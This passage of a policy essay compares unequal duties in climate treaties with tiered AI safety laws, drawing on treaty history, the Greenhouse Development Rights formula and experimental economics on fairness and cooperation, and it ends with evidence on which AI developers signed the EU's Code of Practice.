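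The judges treated unequal duties as a basic but not fixed principle of climate law. How much care a country must take depends on its means, and whether it counts as developed or developing depends on its present circumstances. That reading fits badly with the 1992 lists. The opinion isn't binding, so its influence will depend mostly on whether national courts and governments rely on it.

### A formula in place of the lists

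Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict published the Greenhouse Development Rights framework in the late 2000s. It would replace the lists with a calculation that anyone could repeat each year, giving each country a "responsibility and capacity index", which is its percentage share of the world's climate effort.

Capacity is income that people can spare. The framework sets a threshold of $7,500 per person per year, adjusted for local prices, and adds up everyone's income above it. Responsibility is the country's emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. In the 2008 version the two count equally:

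index = ½ × (share of world capacity) + ½ × (share of world responsibility).

Suppose the world has two countries. Richland has 100 million people who each earn $47,500, so its capacity is 100 million × $40,000 = $4 trillion. Poorland has a billion people, of whom 900 million earn $4,000 and 100 million earn $17,500. Its capacity is 100 million × $10,000 = $1 trillion. Since 1990 Richland has emitted 45 billion tonnes that count and Poorland 5 billion.

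| | Share of capacity | Share of responsibility | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Poorland | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The formula counts only Poorland's 100 million better-off citizens. A formula that used national averages would give the country no capacity, because its average income of $5,350 is below the threshold.

If the two countries have to cut 2 billion tonnes a year between them, Richland is responsible for 1.7 billion. But suppose it emits only 1.5 billion. Even if it stopped emitting altogether, it would have to pay for 0.2 billion tonnes of cuts in Poorland.

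Ten years later, another 200 million people in Poorland have come to earn $17,500. Its capacity has risen to $3 trillion, or 43% of the total. If its share of past emissions has reached 20%, its index is about 31%, twice what it was, without anyone having to negotiate a new list. Baer and colleagues projected a similar shift for real countries, with China's share rising from about 5.5% in 2010 to 15% in 2030 and the American share falling from a third to about a quarter.

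The formula solves the problem of outdated lists, but countries would still have to consent to it, and no government has agreed to be bound by the result. Countries would also dispute the choices behind it. Counting emissions from 1850 instead of 1990 would increase the obligations of the United States and Britain, and a lower income threshold would increase those of China and India. A country whose share was about to double would have the same reason to withdraw as Canada had, and one whose obligation exceeded its total emissions would probably never join.

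### The ozone treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It too had unequal duties. Developing countries could delay each step of the phase-out by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

Even with the delay, China and India stayed out at first. Their absence mattered, although they used few CFCs at the time, because their combined population of about 1.9 billion could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use then, without passing the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person.

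In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' added costs, such as those of refitting a refrigerator factory. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members also restricted trade with outsiders. They stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, later stopped selling to them, and banned imports of some products containing the gases, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Each new member made staying out more expensive, because outsiders lost another possible customer. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had joined the protocol.

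The ozone treaty therefore differed from Kyoto in three ways that bear on the complaint about exemptions. First, poorer countries had the same duty as everyone else but ten years later, so an American manufacturer that disliked the delay at least knew when it would end. Second, poorer countries had the money to carry out the duty. Third, no country could gain business by refusing.

Joining did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials then acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

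#### Was ozone just cheaper to save?

The rival explanation is that almost any treaty on CFCs would have worked because replacing them cost so little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using American estimates from the time of each. Complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Kyoto would cost it $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

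On those figures, the United States should have phased out CFCs regardless of what other countries did, and its government had no reason to care about a ten-year delay for India. Later estimates of the damage from climate change are much higher, which makes Kyoto look less foolish than it did in 2001, but the gap between the two treaties is so large that any reasonable correction probably wouldn't close it. The ozone fund has received roughly $5 billion since 1991. Muser Press reported that the world spent an average of $1.9 trillion a year on climate projects in 2023 and 2024, or about $5 billion a day.

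The Montreal Protocol's low cost is a better explanation for why rich countries joined than for why poor ones did. China and India stayed out of a cheap treaty until the members offered to pay, and then joined within two years. The timing suggests that the fund helped bring them in, though the falling price of CFC substitutes may have helped too. The members could afford the fund only because the problem was small. The low cost and the treaty's design therefore worked together, so Montreal doesn't prove that the same design would have saved Kyoto.

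### Was it the inequality?

If unequal duties drive parties away, membership should be worst where the duties are most unequal.

| Treaty | Richer countries' duties | Poorer countries' duties | Outside in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out CFCs | The same, ten years later, with funding | Nobody |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Aim at 1990 levels; help pay for others | Plan and report | Nobody; the United States leaves in February 2027 |
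| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts | No cuts | The United States and Canada, among countries with targets |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Own target; help pay for others | Own target | The United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen |

Of these treaties, only Kyoto fits the claim that unequal duties cost treaties their members. Votes in the US Senate are better evidence because they show how the same country responded to different terms. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Nine years later it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed signing any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period.

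A 2022 vote in the US Senate comes closest to separating resentment of unequal duties from concern about their cost. The Senate was considering an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that would cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that had replaced CFCs and that warm the climate. Rich countries had to start cutting them in 2019, but China did not have to until 2029. Senators voted 96 to 0 that China should no longer count as a developing country, then still approved the amendment by 69 to 27. They plainly disliked the unequal treatment, but most did not consider it a good enough reason to reject the treaty. American manufacturers, who expected to sell the replacements, had supported the amendment.

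Countries have also joined or left the climate treaties after changes of government, though the treaties' terms were the same before and after each election. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto for years, partly because developing countries had no targets, and then ratified it in December 2007, as soon as the Labor Party took office. Canada joined Kyoto under the Liberals and left under the Conservatives, whose strongest support was in the oil-producing province of Alberta. The United States has joined or left the Paris Agreement depending on the president's party.

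In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the main conflict over climate policy is inside each country, between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found little support for the usual theory that countries hold back because others would enjoy the benefits without paying. Governments mostly adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether a treaty was in force.

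Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the usual theory doesn't predict that countries will copy one another. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $30, and brings $10 of benefit to that country and $100 to the world. A government that considers only its own country won't make the cut, however much or little other countries cut. A country that ignores what others do may therefore still be leaving the work to them.

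The reply defends the usual theory but doesn't support the claim that unequal duties drive countries away. That claim assumes that governments respond to what other countries have to do, and Aklin and Mildenberger found little sign of this. They also admitted that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. For example, a coal-state senator who wants to protect miners will give the same speech and cast the same vote as one who sincerely resents China's exemption.

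Unfairness can also matter under the domestic account. A coal company can't easily persuade voters in other states to reject a treaty to protect the company's profits, but it can tell them that China has no duties, and many will agree that this is wrong. This argument is most useful to the losers when the duties are expensive enough to create many of them, which would explain why the exemption hurt Kyoto and did Montreal no visible harm. Finding out how much voters care about the inequality for its own sake would take different evidence, such as experiments that vary only how a burden is shared.

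### From states to AI developers

The largest difference is that companies can't refuse a law the way states can refuse a treaty. The United States only had to send a letter and wait a year to leave the Paris Agreement. Google can't opt out of SB 53 while it does business in California, however unfair it thinks the exemption for smaller developers is. It could stop offering its models there, but it would lose a huge market, much as a country outside the Montreal Protocol lost its trade in refrigerators. A developer that resents the law is more likely to lobby against it or do the minimum, and the climate treaties provide little evidence of how often that happens.

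The analogy is closer for voluntary commitments, which developers can decline as freely as states decline treaties. The safety frameworks California requires also resemble Paris pledges, since each large developer writes its own and largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. Few developers are likely to refuse such terms, but if Paris is any guide, their promises may add up to much less than the problem requires. Unlike the Paris members, however, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

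Under the Kyoto Protocol, exempt countries' emissions grew until they made up most of the world's total, and the treaty provided no way to limit them without those countries' consent. Compute thresholds that officials can raise but never lower, as in the FRONTIER Act, could fail in the same way if smaller developers' models become dangerous. A revenue test places a growing company under the stricter obligations without its consent, which Annex I never did to a growing country, but the company's models may become dangerous long before its revenue reaches the threshold.

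Exemptions are also riskier for some AI dangers than for the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so cuts by 36 countries still helped when China made none. Careful work by most AI developers may achieve little against criminals, who can choose the least guarded model. Delays also have to be much shorter for AI. A ten-year delay was tolerable for CFCs because the damage built up slowly. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so even a two-year delay for followers would let them release models far more capable than the ones that first worried legislators.

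The difference between laws and treaties also matters less when developers are abroad. An American law can compel both Google and Arcee, but it can do little to compel Moonshot, which can post a model's weights in China for anyone to download. To bind Chinese developers, the United States would need an agreement with the Chinese government, which could refuse to sign on the grounds that American companies had a head start and far more computing power.

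## What do experiments show about unequal burdens?

Experiments can separate resentment of an unequal burden from objections to its cost better than the history of treaties can. Many people will give up money to avoid coming off worse than someone else, but few of them want everyone to bear the same burden. When some players in an experiment are richer, people usually think the richer players should contribute more. Rich and poor players often disagree about how much more, and groups that can't settle this are more likely to fail.

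### The ultimatum game

Three German economists first ran the ultimatum game in 1982. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $10, with a stranger, called the responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept an offer of a single cent.

Most real responders turn down offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is that low mainly because many proposers offer close to half.

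A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 loses $2 and gains nothing except that the proposer loses $8. Critics of unequal duties fear roughly the same thing, that someone will refuse an arrangement that benefits them because it benefits someone else more.

Safety duties impose costs, but players in the standard ultimatum game divide a gain. Some experimenters have therefore given each player $10 and had the pair divide a $10 loss, with both losing everything if the responder rejects the split. In *Gain and Loss Ultimatums* (2005), Buchan, Croson and colleagues found that responders demanded better terms when they were dividing losses than when they were dividing gains. If anything, the usual results may understate how much people mind an unfair share of a burden.

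### A formula for disliking inequality

The best-known model of this behaviour comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. A player's satisfaction is the money they get, minus a penalty for being behind others and a smaller penalty for being ahead:

U_i = x_i − α_i × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0).

Here U_i is player i's satisfaction, x_i is that player's money, x_j is another player j's money, and n is the number of players. Each Σ adds up the gaps between player i and everyone else, and dividing by n − 1 turns the total into an average. The "max" terms count gaps in one direction only, so the first sum covers players who have more than player i and the second covers players who have less. α_i is how much player i minds being behind, and β_i is how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed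 that β_i is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α_i.

The smallest share that a responder will accept follows in a few steps. Call the whole sum 1 and the offer s, and suppose that s is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting is worth 0 because both players then have nothing. The responder accepts if

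s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0,

which rearranges to s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or 25%, so this person would refuse anything under $2.50 out of $10. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with four values of α:

| α | Smallest share accepted | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% |

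In that population, 40% of responders would refuse an offer of 30%, and 70% would refuse an offer of 20%.

The same formula gives the point at which someone will sacrifice money to reduce the payoff of a person who is ahead. They will give up $1 if doing so costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $3 for α = 0.5 and $1.25 for α = 4. So most people in the model accept an unequal deal unless refusing it would cost the other side far more than it would cost them.

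In Bolton and Ockenfels's alternative, *ERC* (2000), people care about their own money and their share of the group's total, and they prefer that share to equal the average. Someone with the average share is therefore not bothered by a gap between two other people, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's model that person would mind being behind one and ahead of the other.

#### How well does the model fit?

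In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Binmore and Shaked argued that results from the ultimatum game were too coarse to determine the model's values of α and β, which left Fehr and Schmidt free to choose values that suited the other games they wanted to explain. Later tests have partly supported this criticism. The model predicts average behaviour fairly well in many games, but a person's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to their behaviour in another.

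*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collected 289 estimates of the two numbers from 40 articles. The weighted average of α was 0.467, which gives a smallest acceptable share of 24%. Correcting for journals' possible preference for striking results lowered the average to 0.34, which gives 20%. But the unweighted median was only 0.12, which gives about 10%, and roughly four in ten estimates of α were zero or negative. In studies that estimated both numbers, people minded being behind more than being ahead only about 40% of the time, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people generally do.

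People therefore seem to dislike inequality on average, but how much they dislike it varies widely and depends on the setting. Nunnari and Pozzi found higher values of α in games where another player's choices mattered than in tasks where people only chose between payments, which suggests that some of the apparent dislike of inequality is anger at whoever caused it.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this by giving a proposer two ways to divide ten points. One was always to keep eight and offer two. Among responders, 44% rejected that offer when the other option was an even split, but only 9% rejected it when the other option was to keep all ten points. The offer was the same in both cases, so responders were judging the proposer's choice as well as the result. An unequal duty may cause more resentment if lawmakers could easily have written an equal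 one.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) used choices by 96 people to separate such feelings from moral concern, which here means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It concluded that people reject offers because they dislike being behind the proposer, and that moral concern makes those people more demanding but would not by itself lead anyone to reject an offer.

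#### Efficiency, stakes and students

People sometimes prefer a larger total to a more equal split. In Engelmann and Strobel's 2004 experiments, one person chose among several ways to pay two others, one richer and one poorer than the chooser. In some versions, the chooser's own payment was the same whatever they picked. Many chose the option with the largest total even when the extra money went to the richer person, and many others chose whatever was best for the poorest person. Once Engelmann and Strobel accounted for these two motives, a dislike of inequality explained little more about the choices.

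This matters for tiered duties because someone who cares about the total may willingly accept a heavier burden if it prevents more harm. But Engelmann and Strobel's players may have been unusual. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated part of the experiment in 2006 and found that economics students favored the largest total much more than other people, who more often chose the equal split.

The same worry applies to the ultimatum game. About two-thirds of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected came from groups made up mostly of economics or business students, and the median sum at stake was $10. Responders rejected offers less often when more money was at stake. In Indonesia, according to Fehr and Schmidt, the usual pattern held even when the sum was three months' income. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues raised the sum in Indian villages to about 1,600 hours' wages (*Stakes Matter in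 Ultimatum Games*, 2011), and responders then hardly ever rejected even a low offer. The situation of a company deciding whether to give up a market worth billions is closer to that of those villagers than to that of a student playing for $10.

### Groups that pay for something together

Many developers pay for safety and everyone benefits from it, so it is more like a public goods game than a bargain between two people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr ran the standard experiment on conditional cooperation in 2001. In groups of four, each student got 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid every member 0.4 tokens, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost its giver 0.6. The experimenters asked 44 students how much they would give for each average amount the others might give.

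Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose, up to a point, and then gave less. Thöni and Volk pooled 17 replications in 2018 and found that about three-fifths of participants were conditional cooperators and about a fifth gave nothing.

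Conditional cooperation is fragile because one member who doesn't contribute can bring down a whole group. Suppose three members each match what the other three gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 20 tokens, each next gives

(20 + 20 + 0)/3 ≈ 13.3,

and their contributions keep falling by a third each round. After five rounds, they give under 3 tokens each. Even without the fourth member the group would slowly unravel, since most of the conditional cooperators in the 2001 experiment gave slightly less than they expected from others.

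Someone with an exemption contributes as little as a free rider. Whether the other players react to both in the same way presumably depends on whether they accept the reason for the exemption. The standard game can't test this because all its players are alike.

### Rich and poor players facing a shared loss

In 2008, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed a game that more closely resembles preventing a catastrophe. Each student in a group of six started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it. When the chance of loss was 90%, five groups out of ten reached the target and the rest narrowly missed it. Only one group out of ten reached it when the chance was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

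All those players had the same amount of money. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) kept the target and the 50% chance of loss, but had a computer make everyone's choices in the first three rounds. The experiment had 240 students in 40 groups. In half of the groups, the computer had every player pay €2 a round. In the other half, it had three "poor" players pay €4 a round and three "rich" players pay nothing, so the rich still had €40 when the real choices began and the poor had €28. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to give.

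| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each cell, these differences are uncertain. If inequality had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between five successes and two, in that direction, about 17% of the time. The evidence for an effect of announcements in unequal groups is somewhat stronger, with a corresponding probability of about 8.5%.

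#### Why identical contributions didn't appeal to the poor

After the first three rounds the account held €36, so the group needed another €84 over seven rounds, or €2 from each player per round. If everyone paid that, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. If nobody paid anything more, half of the groups would lose everything, so a rich player could expect €20 and a poor one €14. Equal payments would therefore gain a rich player €6 and a poor player nothing. If the rich instead averaged €3 a round and the poor €1, the rich would finish with €19 and the poor with €21, roughly offsetting the unequal start.

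Successful groups did something close to this. By the end, rich and poor players in these groups had each paid in about €20, counting the rounds that the computer controlled. In the groups that failed, the rich had paid about €13 and the poor about €18. The rich players' first free choice was already a good sign of the outcome, averaging €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed.

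When Tavoni and colleagues asked players afterwards whether the rich should have given more in the rounds that players controlled, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed. Among the rich, 75% agreed in successful groups and 53% in failing groups, although players may have adjusted their opinions to match the outcome they had just seen.

The game doesn't show which principle persuaded them. The rich had more money and had paid nothing while others paid, so someone who believed in ability to pay would have given the same answer as someone who wanted the rich to make up for the past.

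#### When the poor pay more

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, got a different result in a similar game. They recruited 240 people online and put them into groups of four. In each group, two members had £20 and two had £10. The group had to contribute £30, half its members' total, to avoid a 50% chance of losing the rest.

Before playing, participants said what they thought a fair total contribution would be. The average answers were £7.50 for a rich player and £4.04 for a poor one. At those amounts, two rich and two poor players would contribute about £23, well short of the £30 target. About half of the participants named amounts that added up to exactly £30, 42% named too little, and 8% named more than enough.

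Roughly three-fifths of both rich and poor thought that everyone should give the same proportion of their money. The rest leaned towards the rule that suited them:

| | Rich players | Poor players |
|---|---|---|
| The rich should give a larger proportion | 7% | 23% |
| The poor should give a larger proportion | 32% | 15% |

This self-serving bias was modest, and the average amounts that rich and poor players called fair did not differ significantly. The experimenters had just made everyone work out that the average player needed to give £7.50, which may have pulled some answers about the rich towards that figure.

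About 80% of the groups reached the target anyway, because people gave more than they had called fair. Most of the extra money came from the poor, who gave 62% of their money on average, while the rich gave 48%. In successful groups, a poor player kept about £3.20 but could have expected £5 if nobody had given anything. A rich player kept about £10.10, compared with an expected £10. The poor therefore paid for the group's success, and inequality within these groups grew.

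*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reported a similar pattern in groups of six whose members started with between €20 and €60. The poorest members gave a much larger share of their money than the richest.

These results are hard to reconcile with Tavoni and colleagues' conclusion that the poor won't make up for what the rich fail to do. One possible reason is that the poor players in the 2011 game had just watched the rich pay nothing for three rounds, so they had something to resent besides the difference in wealth. The later game had no such history, and its players could choose from only a few fixed amounts. A poor player who gave the same amount as a rich one therefore gave a larger share of their money, since £1.50 is 15% of £10 but 7.5% of £20.

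How the rich had become rich didn't seem to matter. Malthouse and colleagues gave the larger sum to the best performers in an arithmetic task in some groups and to lottery winners in others, and contributions and opinions about fairness differed little between the two. An older finding that proposers offer less when they have earned their role, as if this entitled them to more, is also in doubt. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reported three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, and none reproduced it.

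### Which rule do unequal groups enforce?

Players in these climate games could protest only by giving less. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2013), Reuben and Riedl let players fine one another. Some groups had one member with more money than the rest, while others had one member who gained more from each token in the common fund.

Reuben and Riedl first asked people who weren't playing what a fair rule would be. These people had clear views but disagreed with each other. Some favoured equal contributions, some favoured contributions in proportion to means or benefits, and others favoured whatever earned the group most. In the games without fines, contributions gradually fell towards zero in every type of group. When players could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, contributions rose and settled into patterns that differed between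 types of group.

In the 2009 version of the study, Reuben and Riedl reported that groups used fines to make richer members give more to the fund, but not to make members give more if they benefited more from it. This is some support for basing duties on resources, at least as a rule that people will accept and enforce, though the study did not test a rule based on who causes the danger.

#### How much inequality cooperation can survive

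In *Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues asked when unequal players have enough reason to keep cooperating. They let players differ in wealth and in productivity, meaning how much good each dollar they contribute does.

A simple case with two players shows the logic. Suppose each dollar in the fund grows to $1.60, which the two then share equally. Whoever puts in a dollar gets back 80 cents and so loses 20, while the other player gains 80. If the rich player has R dollars a round, the poor player has P, and both put in everything, the rich player loses 0.2R on their own contribution and gains 0.8P from the other's. If the two expect to play for a very long time, and each would stop giving for good once the other did, the rich player has a reason to cooperate only if

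0.8P ≥ 0.2R,

so the rich player can have at most four times as much as the poor one. Beyond that, what the poor player contributes is too small to be worth keeping.

If productivity differs, so that the rich player's dollars grow to $1.90 and the poor player's to $1.30, the rich player loses only 5 cents per dollar contributed and gains 65 cents from each of the poor player's dollars. Cooperation can then survive until the rich player has 13 times as much as the poor player. If the growth rates are swapped, the rich player loses 35 cents per dollar and gains 95 cents from each of the poor player's, so cooperation can survive only until the rich player has about 2.7 times as much.

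| Whose money does more good | Largest ratio of wealth at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| The same for both | 4 |
| The rich player's | 13 |
| The poor player's | 2.7 |

Hauser and colleagues tested the theory with pairs of people online. Pairs cooperated well when the richer player was also the more productive one, whose money could do more good. Cooperation broke down when the poorer player was more productive. Inequality therefore did not ruin cooperation in itself, and its effect depended on which player had more money.

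A large player can stop contributing because it calculates that a small partner's contribution is worth too little to protect. To an observer, this would look the same as stopping out of resentment, even if the player felt none.

### Voters and negotiators

Surveys on climate policy reach people who aren't students and ask about burdens much larger than €40. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) showed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical treaties and asked which they preferred. The treaties varied randomly in their monthly cost to a household, how many countries took part, how those countries divided the costs, and whether countries that broke their promises were punished.

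Higher costs reduced support the most, and people preferred treaties with more members. Treaties under which only rich countries paid were less popular than those under which countries paid in proportion to their emissions. Respondents in these four rich countries therefore seemed to object more to fully exempting other countries than to paying a larger amount themselves. American senators took a similar position in 1997, when they wanted developing countries to have some limits but did not insist on equal ones.

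However, voters don't seem to support cooperation only when others cooperate. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Tingley and Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their own country to restrain its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. Many more supported imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries or shaming them publicly. When Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) told some Americans and Chinese that other countries would fail to keep their Paris Agreement promises, it did little to reduce support for their own country's membership.

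People give up no money when they answer a survey, so surveys may make them look more generous than they are. But the gap between laboratory and survey results probably also arises because a player in a public goods game who is angry at a free rider can usually respond only by giving less, which hurts everyone. When Tingley and Tomz offered people a way to put pressure on the free rider directly, people tended to prefer that to giving less. The fines in Reuben and Riedl's games also put pressure on free riders directly.

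#### Fairness that happens to be cheap

Negotiators often talk about fairness, and tend to favour the version that costs them least. For *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2010), Lange, Löschel and colleagues asked climate policy workers around the world which fairness rules they thought the main countries and regions supported. Respondents mostly named the rules that would be cheapest for each country or region. They were also more willing to credit a region with good motives if it was their own or shared their preferences.

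Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues found much the same among the American and Chinese public in *A Fair Share* (2013). Americans preferred to divide the cost of cutting emissions according to countries' current emissions, while Chinese respondents preferred to divide it according to past emissions. Each group preferred the rule that was less costly for its own country.

To test whether people in different countries sincerely hold different ideas of fairness, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010) had people involved in climate negotiations play games that measured their α and β. They found no regional differences large enough to explain the dispute, and concluded that national interests explained it better.

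People may still believe the arguments that suit them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. They read the same evidence, guessed what a judge would award, and then tried to settle. When participants knew their side before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle.

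The experimenters paid participants for accurate guesses, so exaggerating would have cost them money. Knowing their role had changed what they noticed in the evidence. People will therefore probably find it easier to agree on a rule for dividing burdens before they know who will be in which class. AI laws come too late for that with the largest developers, whose class is already known.

### Do firms behave like people?

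In a company, only the managers and staff can feel resentment. Whether their feelings affect what the company does depends on how it makes decisions, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed.

Groups tend to be more hard-headed than individuals. In 1998 Bornstein and Yaniv had teams of three play the ultimatum game against other teams, discussing each move before deciding. Teams offered less than individuals did, and were willing to accept less. In most later experiments with other games, teams also came closer than individuals to the selfish, calculating player of economic theory. If boards of directors behave like these teams, companies will probably reject profitable arrangements as unfair less often than individuals would.

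A group can also become more selfish when it chooses someone to act for it. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment that used the climate game with 630 German students. In one version, 18 students formed six teams, and each team elected a representative to decide how much to contribute. The teams could vote their representative out between games. They tended to elect selfish players, who kept giving less than their share until fairer players made up most of the difference. The groups often reached the target, and the selfish representatives' teams earned the most.

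A chief executive is in a similar position to these representatives, since shareholders may reward someone who gets others to carry the burden. That incentive would make a company do less than its share whether or not the shares were fair.

Experienced negotiators are an important exception. For *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. These leaders rejected low offers in the ultimatum game more often than students or the general public did, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. They may have done so out of a concern for fairness, or because they had learned that people who refuse bad offers get better ones later. But they were playing for themselves, and for far less money than they handle at work, so the study doesn't show that they would refuse a low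 offer at their employer's expense.

#### What competition does to fairness

Markets can stop people from acting on even a strong dislike of inequality. Fehr and Schmidt used their model to explain a 1991 game in which nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could take only the best offer. The responder was getting nearly everything within about six rounds in all four countries where experimenters ran the game. People playing the ordinary ultimatum game in the same countries made much more equal offers.

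The reason is that no proposer can prevent the unequal outcome alone. If one holds out for an even split, another will offer more, and the one who held out gets nothing while the outcome is still unequal. A version with one proposer and several responders worked the same way. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, because somebody else would accept it if they didn't.

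Most companies under a law with unequal duties could not end a rival's exemption by leaving the market in protest, so Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that even managers who hate the inequality will stay and compete.

But the prediction changes when a single player can cancel the deal. Fehr and Schmidt described a variant in which the winning proposer can withdraw after the responder has chosen, leaving everyone with nothing. A proposer with a high α might withdraw to avoid a very unequal split, and a responder who expects this may choose a more even offer. Each developer in a voluntary pact among a few leading AI developers would have this kind of power if the others refused to go ahead without it.

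Employees also have a little of this power. They can seldom change their company's safety obligations, but they can put less effort into meeting them. *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2025), describes laboratory and field studies that agree on how unequal pay affects morale at work. Those studies concern pay, and nobody seems to have tested whether staff do safety work less carefully when they know a rival's staff don't have to do it.

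## Do AI developers take part less when they think the rules unfair?

Few AI developers seem to have refused safety rules because other developers had lighter ones. Companies complain about unequal duties fairly often, but many take part anyway, and those that refuse mostly give other reasons. Rivals' behaviour has had a clearer effect on voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures, partly because it expected competitors not to pause.

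A developer can take part by signing a voluntary code, supporting a bill or at least not fighting it, staying in a market after its rules tighten, or taking precautions that no law requires. Many companies do only some of these. For example, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 but drafted a safety pledge for the White House a year later.

### Who signed the EU's Code

The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names in September 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with very small firms such as the French start-up Pleias. Meta had not signed any part of the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which has the heaviest duties. So seven of these eight well-known Western developers had accepted that chapter.

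Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also feared it would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts of the Code and the Act harmful to innovation (The Star, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

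Neither company cited lighter treatment of smaller developers as a reason. Both could give whichever reasons sounded best, and a complaint about unfairness usually sounds better than one about cost, so the omission is some evidence that unfairness didn't matter much to them. But the Code makes only modest allowances for small companies, so Meta had little inequality to complain about. A code that fully exempted Meta's smaller rivals would have been a better test.

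The small firms' signatures are weak evidence in the other direction. The safety chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, and most of the small signatories have almost certainly never trained one. They took on the duties about documentation and copyright, and got some good publicity. The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, eight little-known signatories, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, had gone, and one new firm had joined. Some of the eight may not have provided general-purpose models, in which case they had no reason to sign.

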